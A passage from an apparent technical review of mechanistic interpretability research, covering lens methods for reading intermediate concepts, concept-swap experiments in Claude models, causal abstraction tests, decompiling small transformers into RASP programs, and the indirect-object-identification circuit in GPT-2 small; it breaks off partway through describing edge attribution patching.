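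The geometry of the model's vocabulary predicted the type of processing much better. For each task, the researchers used 100 examples to fit a single shift from the input's embedding (its vector before the first layer) to the output direction of the answer's first token, then tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the weaker the intermediate concept tended to be ($r^2 = 0.65$, and 0.66 on average over five models). The researchers propose that training turns some combined relations into a single stored relation, and that models chain operations when they have no such stored relation.

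The correlation supports this idea but doesn't prove it. It is based on a dozen tasks, and a shift can also score well because a task's answers are similar. Birth years, for instance, begin with one of a few tokens, so one shift might land close to all of them. The correlation fell to 0.30 with a different method of decoding the activations.

Failing to find an intermediate answer with the logit lens doesn't prove that the model computes the final answer directly. The intermediate, such as the director of *Cape Fear*, could be present in a form that the lens can't read. An intermediate that the lens can read could also be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore added a causal check, using pairs of tasks that share the first step but not the second.

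Suppose the model is translating the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish. The researchers patch in an activation from another run, in which the model is translating the antonym of "excessive" into German. They choose the activation where the antonym "insufficient" is most readable. If this activation carries only that concept, the model should now give the Spanish word for "insufficient".

The patch provides some causal evidence of a chain in the antonym tasks but almost none in the arithmetic tasks. In the antonym tasks, it lowered the original Spanish answer by an average of 0.95 on the researchers' measure of effect and raised the expected new Spanish answer by 0.20. But it also raised the German translation of the new antonym by 0.24, so the activation must have also carried the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies and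 their products, though within those tasks they were larger in examples with a readable intermediate than in those without one. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly transferred the finished answer from the other run.

### Reading and swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

A cleaner test needs a better way to locate the intermediate concept, and the Jacobian lens provides one. The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the output, whereas the Jacobian lens estimates how each layer's directions relate to the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to identify representations that a model is ready to put into words. When they used it on Anthropic's Claude models, they found that it also reveals intermediate steps that the models never write down.

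Imagine changing the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change affects the model's final state at that position and at every later position $t'$. A Jacobian records these effects to a first approximation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 varied texts, which gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

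The average is over unrelated texts so that the matrix captures what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than its use in one sentence. Hernandez and colleagues had also averaged Jacobians, but separately for each relation.

To read an activation, the researcher first translates it into the output's directions and then applies the model's usual last steps:

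$$z = J_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \text{logits} = W_U \, N(z)$$

Here $N$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the final matrix. Sorting the logits gives a ranking of all tokens. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this method would be the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, such as "spider" or "ant".

Swapping two concepts means exchanging how strongly the activation contains each direction. Let the columns of $V$ be the two directions. Then

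$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ contains the amounts of the two concepts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. With invented numbers, let the spider direction be (1, 0, 0), the ant direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (5.6, 0.8, 7). This activation contains 5 units of spider, 1 unit of ant and an unrelated remainder of (0, 0, 7). After the swap it contains 1 unit of spider and 5 of ant, which makes (4, 4, 7), and the remainder is unchanged.

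The pseudoinverse accounts for the overlap between the directions. A dot product with the original activation would give the ant direction a score of 4, and three of those points would come from its overlap with the spider direction.

### Swapping the intermediate concept

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. As in the Texas and California test, Gurnee and colleagues then made a swap, replacing the model's representation of spider with that of ant at every position, and the top answer became "6".

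They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time picking a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The ant direction might have worked only because it contains some of the answer "6". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect in the same layers. In the successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent. This is consistent with the model identifying the animal first and then using it to find the number of legs.

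A second control tested whether the lens directions matter more than other parts of the same concept's representation. To represent each intermediate concept without using the lens, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the lens part in later layers. Most of a model's representation of Texas may therefore play little role in producing the answer "Austin".

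Chains can have more than two steps. When Opus 4.5 calculates "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens shows 21 reaching the top rank about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, in the final layers. The steps aren't completely separate, since all three numbers start to rise together much earlier. But patching experiments confirmed that they influence the answer at these successive depths.

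Intermediate concepts can also be plans. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the line. Replacing that concept with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" means that the planned word also influenced the wording before it.

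### One concept, several operations

If "capital of" is an operation that works on any country, a representation of China should also work as input to other operations. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying the same swap from France to China in several prompts about France. The model then gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

This makes the objection that the China direction already contains the answer less plausible. The direction would need to contain "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" at once. The model would still have to use the question to select among them, which is an operation on a replaceable concept.

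Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. The model may process small numbers differently or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't capture.

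### What the model does without these representations

The swap also reveals information that is readable but not used for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, then swapped Spanish for French at the positions of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
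| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all the tasks, including the two that the swap did not affect. A readable intermediate concept therefore doesn't prove that the model chained operations. This is also a reason for caution about the examples Khandelwal and Pavlick classed as compositional.

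Sometimes the model uses information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no line lengths appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". A swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65". When the model was asked for the number's first letter, the swap changed its answer from F to S. The same swap didn't move the line breaks. The model therefore uses the length in two ways, only one of which goes through the concept that the lens reads.

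To measure how much the model depends on such concepts in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They left in the directions for words the model was about to say, to target intermediate processing. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell nearly to zero.

Even then, Sonnet 4.5 performed almost normally on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a text. It did much worse on open-ended trivia questions, translation, summarisation and analogies, falling well below an undamaged Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced the internal ones.

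The number of steps in a question therefore doesn't fully determine whether answering it requires these representations, since even a single-fact trivia question can depend on them. The ablation removes ten directions at once and may also destroy information about the topic or the task, so the collapse on two-step questions can't be attributed to losing the intermediate concept alone. The individual swaps are more specific evidence that the model chains operations.

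### Limits of the lens and outside checks

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so a state name that takes several tokens, as "New Hampshire" usually does, has no direction of its own in the basic version. Gurnee and colleagues developed extensions for longer phrases but expect these can be improved. They also note that the readout is an unordered collection of concepts. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to a human reader.

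Anthropic built the models, developed the lens and ran the experiments, so outside evidence is valuable. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applied the lens to Google's openly available Gemma-3-4b. After "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the new lens finds the intermediate concept earlier, but it is only one example of reading out a concept, and it does not test whether Gemma uses that concept. The article interprets the 76 successes in 192 trials as meaningful evidence that operations share a concept, but not as evidence of complete control over the answer.

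Anthropic also invited comments from outside researchers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that the lens directions run through ordinary units that also carry other information. In the terms used above, the concepts can vary independently without being physically separate. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary after several exchanges with an Anthropic researcher, and the study changed partly in response to their questions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also contributed a commentary, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

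### Combining operations by adding vectors

A researcher can also test for chaining by supplying two operations and checking whether the model combines them. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) did this in *AlgoTrace* with operations they found in written reasoning. Their problems included competition mathematics, logic puzzles and the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

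They first grouped the activations from one layer of Microsoft's Phi-4 into 50 clusters and labelled each cluster based on the text around its tokens. One cluster, for example, covered places where the model chose the nearest unvisited city. They then computed a "primitive vector" for a cluster by averaging the outputs of 35 attention heads over all its tokens. They used the heads with the strongest effects in the function-vector procedure of Todd and colleagues.

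Adding the nearest-city vector to Phi-4's residual stream raised the share of nearest-city routes by 56.1%. The vector for generating a route raised the number of distinct routes by 143.9%. Both figures come from the best combination of layer and strength. At one fixed setting, the increase was 0.7% for the nearest-city vector and 58.4% for the route vector. The vector for calculating distances had a side effect: at the setting where it worked best, the model stopped producing nearest-city routes.

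Some operations transferred well to a new setting. The researchers took vectors for "return the first node" and "return the last node" from a simple task about paths, then injected them just after Phi-4 had written a route. Each vector made the model mention the corresponding city on the route, first or last, more often and had no significant effect on mentions of the other.

To test composition, Lippl and colleagues used two simple tasks, finding the last node of a path and finding the node with the higher reward. In the combined task, the model must find the end node with the highest reward. In one prompt, the paths end in A and V, with rewards of 65 and 15, while a node Y that lies on neither path has a reward of 75. The correct answer is A, but a model that only compared rewards would choose Y.

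Llama-3-8B could do the combined task only when the prompt contained solved examples. Adding the sum of the two vectors to a prompt without examples brought the model close to its performance with examples, and worked better than adding either vector alone. The same method worked in some but not all of the other models tested, which were Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and three Qwen models. Lippl and colleagues suggest that different models may combine operations in different ways.

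Even where adding two vectors works, their sum doesn't specify the order of the operations. Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1418, while doubling first and then adding 10 gives 1408, but the sum of an "add 10" vector and a "double" vector is the same in both cases. If a model performs the steps in the right order, the order must come from the prompt or from the layers that carry out the operations. AlgoTrace therefore shows that some models can combine separately supplied operations, but not that they normally answer by chaining them.

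### How often a chain is the right description

The best estimate of how often a model chains operations on two-step factual questions that spell out both operations comes from the intermediate swaps in Claude, which succeeded in 54% to 70% of cases. The true share could be higher, since some swaps probably failed only because the lens captured the concept poorly. For two-step questions in general, it could be lower, because the researchers chose questions with a known intermediate and checked that the lens could read it. Even when a swap succeeds, the model may also use a direct shortcut alongside the chain, as in the Dallas graph.

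When the prompt shows only inputs and answers, the share of cases that a chain plausibly describes depends heavily on the task. In the small Llama model, it is nearly all of the antonym translations and almost none of the questions about directors' years of birth. Both tasks can be written as two steps, so the wording of a question is a poor guide to the model's method. A researcher who wants to claim that a model chains operations on some kind of prompt has to run the swap on that kind of prompt.

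Few predictions in ordinary text are answers to two-step questions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions while the model read ordinary documents, the next-token prediction at most positions changed much less than on the two-step questions. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

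## How can we test that a model runs a proposed program?

Each swap in the previous section tested a single intermediate concept. To show that a model runs a whole program, we have to find a counterpart in the model for each variable in the program and check that changing the counterpart affects the output in the same way as changing the variable. If this holds for every such change, the program is a causal abstraction of the model, a simplified description that stays correct under interventions.

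### Swapping a variable and its counterpart

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network runs this program:

$$P = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = P + z$$

The researcher aligns the partial sum $P$ with a location $L$ in the network, such as a group of neurons, and picks two inputs, a base and a source. An interchange intervention then makes the same change to the program and the network.

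1. Run the program on the base, but give $P$ the value it has for the source.
2. Run the network on the base, but give $L$ the activation it has for the source.
3. Compare the two outputs.

With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), $P$ becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Step 2 is ordinary activation patching, but here the program predicts the exact result. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) measures partial success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the model's output matches the program's.

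The table shows the test applied to two imaginary networks that both add correctly. Network A stores $x + y$ at $L$. Network B stores only $y$ at $L$ and passes $x$ on through other neurons.

| Base | Source | Program | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (2, 2, 5) | (2, 7, 1) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| (3, 1, 4) | (1, 3, 9) | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| (5, 4, 1) | (2, 4, 8) | 7 | 7 | 10 |

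Network A agrees with the program in all four cases, so its interchange accuracy is 100%. Network B scores 25%, agreeing in one case only because the base and the source happen to have the same $x$. If the researcher drew the numbers from 1 to 10 at random, this would happen in a tenth of pairs, and Network B would score about 10%. If every pair had the same $x$, it would score 100%. The accuracy therefore means little unless the proposed program and the alternatives give different outputs on the pairs tested.

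### Why matching outputs is not enough

Comparing outputs on normal inputs cannot distinguish Network A from Network B, since both always give the right sum. *Inducing Causal Structure* describes the same problem in a small network that computes a Boolean function. The network was right on all four possible inputs but failed six of 32 interchange tests, one for each combination of two intermediate variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs. Its accuracy on these tests was 81.25%.

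*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the model's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too.

Causal scrubbing instead tests whether the behaviour stays the same when we replace activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 7) have the same partial sum, so patching $L$ from the second into the first should leave the output at 6, but Network B would output 5.

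In a language model, the researcher also has to find $L$. A variable may occupy a direction or subspace that many neurons share, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) searches for it automatically. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the subspace until swaps within it reproduce the program's outputs as closely as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies this kind of search to Llama.

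Researchers can also compare several programs at each layer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. It compares five programs: one in which the layer has added nothing yet, three in which it has added one of the possible pairs, and one in which it has added all three numbers. Interchange accuracy shows which program fits each layer best.

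A flexible enough search can make any program fit. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, without the assumption that models represent concepts linearly, a researcher can align any program with any network. A high score is therefore stronger evidence when the search was limited to simple alignments, such as linear subspaces.

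### A programming language for transformers

Interchange tests require a candidate program, and for many tasks it is unclear what to propose. We can instead extract the program from the model's weights, but this requires a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in 2021.

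| Operation | Counterpart in the transformer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | An attention head's scores | Rates how relevant each earlier position is to the current one |
| `aggregate` | An attention head's output | Averages a variable over positions, weighted by those ratings |
| `element_wise_op` | An MLP block | Transforms the variables at one position |
| `project` | The final matrix | Turns a variable into logits |

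Researchers could already compile RASP programs into transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage method for doing the reverse, extracting RASP programs from transformers that learned their tasks through ordinary training.

The first stage rewrites the whole network as a program without simplifying it. The program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. It then creates a new variable for every path information can take through the network. The variables mostly keep readable dimensions, such as one per vocabulary token, whereas a single dimension of the residual stream usually means nothing to a reader.

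Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block by an amount that depends on the input. The rewriting is exact only if this step, called layer normalisation, is a fixed linear operation, so Huang and colleagues replace it with one. The method therefore works only on networks that behave almost the same after the replacement.

The resulting program can be very long. In a network with one layer and four heads, each head can compare the two starting variables in four ways and copy either of them. Each head therefore needs six lines, and the complete program has 56 lines. Each additional layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head can compare every pair of them. With four layers, the program has 16,201,616 lines.

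The second stage removes unneeded connections from the program. Each connection gets an adjustable gate, and an optimiser closes as many gates as it can while keeping the program's predictions close to the network's. Closing a gate replaces its input with a constant, so this is a form of ablation. To avoid writing out millions of lines, Huang and colleagues prune large groups of connections first and expand only the groups that remain.

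The third stage replaces learned matrices and functions with simple named ones, such as "equals" or "one position earlier", if this preserves the predictions. A person has to inspect whatever the library of named operations doesn't cover.

Decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program and the network make the same prediction at every position the network was trained to predict. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to the same three lines. These lines count the tokens and use the counts as logits, so the program predicts the most frequent token.

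### A recovered program

In another task, the network had to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. It received "14 23 6 9" and a separator, and had to write "14 23 6 9" again. The program from a two-layer network with one head per layer was, in slightly simplified form:

```
s1 = select(k=pos, q=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(k=a1, q=token, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
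logits = project(a2)
prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

`q` refers to the current position and `k` to the position it attends to. The first two lines label every position with the token before it, so the position of 23 gets the label 14. If the network has just written 14, the next two lines find the position labeled 14, which contains 23, and copy 23 as the next output. Special rules for the markers make the copy begin with the first number and stop after the last.

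This mechanism is an induction head, which researchers had earlier found by hand in language models. It is a modular explanation as defined at the start, because it applies two named operations, "get the previous token" and "find a match", to separately represented variables. The same six lines work for a list of any length. A circuit drawn over individual positions would need connections from every position, because the matching pair of numbers could be anywhere in the list.

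### Which networks can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and residual streams of 16 to 256 dimensions. They trained each network on a single task with inputs of at most 50 tokens, then tested it on inputs of up to 150 tokens to see whether it had learned a procedure that works at any length. For each task, they kept at least the network that generalised best.

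| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, counting and copying | 8 | All 8 |
| | 3 did not | None |
| 17 formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 |
| | 3 did not | None |

The algorithmic tasks on which no network generalised were copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones). On five formal languages, the networks generalised but the method couldn't decompile them. These networks all needed the original layer normalisation. They may still run a short program that the method can't express.

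The researchers could decompile the copying network only late in training. After 1,400 steps, it correctly copied 99.9% of lists of the training length but only 81% of the longest lists, and they could not decompile it. The finished network copied about 99% of the longest lists, and they decompiled it into the program above.

The test itself could cause part of this pattern, because the program must also match the network on long inputs, where a failing network may behave erratically. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and required a match only on the short inputs. Three of the networks could then be decompiled. The other three seem to produce even their correct answers through something more complex than a short program.

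Generalising and having a readable program are also less closely linked across repeated training runs. The researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting points. On one task, two networks could be decompiled even though none of the ten generalised. On another, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

These repeated runs also show that different circuits can yield the same program. All ten networks for the most frequent character gave the same program, even though pruning had left seven different graphs of components and connections. This is possible because the program doesn't record which layer or head carries out each step.

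These networks are much smaller and more specialized than large language models. The largest has roughly 3 million weights in its layers and does one task with a small vocabulary. The method also assumes that a model encodes positions as GPT-2 does, which most current models don't. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model corresponds to a short RASP program, because its training data are too varied. They consider it plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are some evidence for this, but they leave the question for future work.

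### Several programs can pass the same tests

Meeting the 90% criterion shows that a short program is sufficient to reproduce a network's predictions, but other programs might do equally well. The same doubt applies to interchange accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate.

Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. More than one natural program computes XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. The two programs always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables.

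Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in both directions.

- **Circuit first.** They listed the possible subgraphs of the network and ran each on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. There were about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
- **Program first.** They took two programs for XOR and tried to align their variables with every possible group of neurons. They found 159 alignments with an interchange accuracy of 100%, and both programs had some.

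As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the program-first method. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. A network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts treat the same program at two locations as two incompatible explanations. Finding a program at two locations is mostly harmless for a modular explanation, which doesn't have to name a location. But two different programs also reached perfect interchange accuracy in one network, which is more serious.

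Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks with the same weights, so their explanations might be more constrained, but six logic gates are too few to extrapolate from. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

There is some evidence that showing that a group of neurons causes an answer doesn't rule out other explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested pre-trained language models from three families on ordinary questions. It took the group of neurons that a standard demonstration would present as the cause of an answer and tested every subset of that group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero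 also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

### How to choose between rival explanations

Méloux and colleagues first ask whether a single explanation is needed. Every alignment with perfect interchange accuracy correctly predicts the effect of every swap tested, so a researcher who only wants to predict or control those effects can use any such alignment. Having more than one is a problem when someone claims that the network computes one program rather than the other.

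Researchers can test that claim more strictly. Palumbo and colleagues object that interchange accuracy compares only final outputs and doesn't directly check that the internal states correspond. Besides the step-by-step comparisons described earlier, they require that the program be able to replace a step of the network's computation. The researcher translates an activation into the program's concepts, runs the program's next step, translates the result back into an activation, and continues the network from there. This should rarely change the output.

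They applied these tests to a small transformer that decides whether the conditions in a logical formula can all be true at once. Each formula had ten conditions and up to five variables. The evidence supported an account in which the first layer parses the conditions and the second tries possible values of the variables. It is less clear that such tests would leave only one explanation for XOR, because the circuit-first search already required each neuron's activations to fit the gate assigned to it, and tens of thousands of labellings passed.

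Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one, because several can tie. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they doubt that a program should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it has one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which the two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other. The network has a symmetry that exchanges them, so any preference that respects this symmetry must rate them equally.

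Some rival explanations may be the same explanation in different forms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them test whether two models share an interpretation without working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then compare the variants' internal representations. If the models share an interpretation, representations from two variants of the same model should be no more alike than those from variants of different models. Their score, called congruity, is near 1 when this holds and near 0 when variants of the same model are always more alike.

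To calibrate the score, they wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers from each program. Four sort the list and two count its elements. The score was high for pairs of transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected how closely the programs were related.

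They then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that a researcher could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. However, someone must first identify which components matter for the task, and the comparison doesn't show which of two rival programs a single model runs.

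Gauderis and colleagues propose a definition of a good explanation that combines faithfulness with simplicity. They describe a model as a diagram of parts, each with its own function, and require an explanation of each part that is detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does. For every part $f$,

$$d\big(f,\ \text{reconstruction of } f \text{ from its explanation}\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two functions and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Calling a part "a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this requirement. If every part passes exactly, the explanations together also reproduce the behaviour of the whole model.

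Among the explanations that are faithful enough, they prefer the one with the shortest total description:

$$L = L_{\text{rep}} + L_{\text{int}}$$

$L_{\text{rep}}$ measures how much description the parts and their connections need. $L_{\text{int}}$ measures how much explanation is needed to relate the parts to concepts that people understand. Suppose a model answers three questions about the home state of each of 1,000 cities. We could describe the model as a single part, which would be a table of 3,000 answers. We could also divide it into one table that maps cities to states and three tables of answers about the 50 states. This takes only 1,000 + 150 = 1,150 entries, plus a few connections, so $L_{\text{rep}}$ is lower. $L_{\text{int}}$ is lower too, because the smaller parts have obvious names.

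A compact set of parts may be harder to understand than the original, so a new division is an improvement only if it reduces $L_{\text{rep}}$ by more than it increases $L_{\text{int}}$. Gauderis and colleagues point to the conjecture that capable models mostly rely on regularities that people can understand, in which case compression and readability would usually go together. They report no experiments, and $L_{\text{int}}$ depends on who is reading. The definition also allows ties, so the two mirror-image explanations would still rank equally.

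## What does a circuit explain, and how is it found?

Circuit researchers usually start by finding the components that cause a behaviour and then try to work out what those components compute, whereas interchange tests check whether a model implements a program proposed in advance. In the best-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts which of two names comes next.

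### A circuit for choosing the right name

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the last clause. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of the sentences. A simple procedure for solving the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

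Wang and colleagues searched for the responsible heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. Path patching changes a head's output only along the direct route to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head, whereas ordinary activation patching changes it for every later part of the model. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name. They first looked for the heads that write the answer, then for the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input.

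The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists the classes in order of processing, with one row for the two that find the repeated name.

| Head class | Where it acts | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went", just after the first "John" | The name that came just before |
| Duplicate token and induction | The second "John" | The position of the first "John", and a signal that the name is a repeat |
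| S-inhibition (S for "subject") | The final "to" | A signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | The final "to" | A copy of the name it attends to, usually "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | A signal that lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | A copy of the name, mainly when the name movers are missing |

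These classes are named operations, so the circuit is also a candidate for a modular explanation. The name movers' operation, "copy the name", applies to names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The duplicate token and induction heads pass on an intermediate variable, which is mostly the position of the name "John" rather than the name itself. The researchers patched these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position information differed. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large. The heads therefore pass a pointer to an earlier word, much as a program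 can pass the address of a value instead of the value.

### Testing the circuit for missing parts

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

This doesn't show that the circuit is complete. When the researchers removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit without the backups could therefore be faithful and still omit heads that the model can use for the task. To detect such omissions, they removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, then compared the average logit differences $F$:

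$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If a circuit contains everything relevant to a task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should worsen their performance by similar amounts. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, but it failed this test when the researchers removed a whole class of heads. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes. But a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap between the circuit and the model found sets for which this gap, called incompleteness, reached up to 3.09, almost as much as the circuit's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

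The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

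They also left the MLP blocks in place. Removing any one of them after the first layer did little damage, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. A complete account would have to include what the MLP blocks contribute.

The circuit explains the choice between two names, which is narrower than predicting the next word. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task was 79.7%, presumably because words other than the two names could also count as wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' averages preserve the information that a name should come next, so their circuit doesn't explain why the model expects a name.

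### Scoring every connection automatically

Tracing this circuit required many rounds of patching and human judgement. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and testing them one at a time takes at least one model run for each. Edge attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov developed a more reliable version with integrated gradients in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). The usual procedure has five steps.

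1. **Write pairs of prompts.** The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The loss $L$ is the logit difference multiplied by −1.
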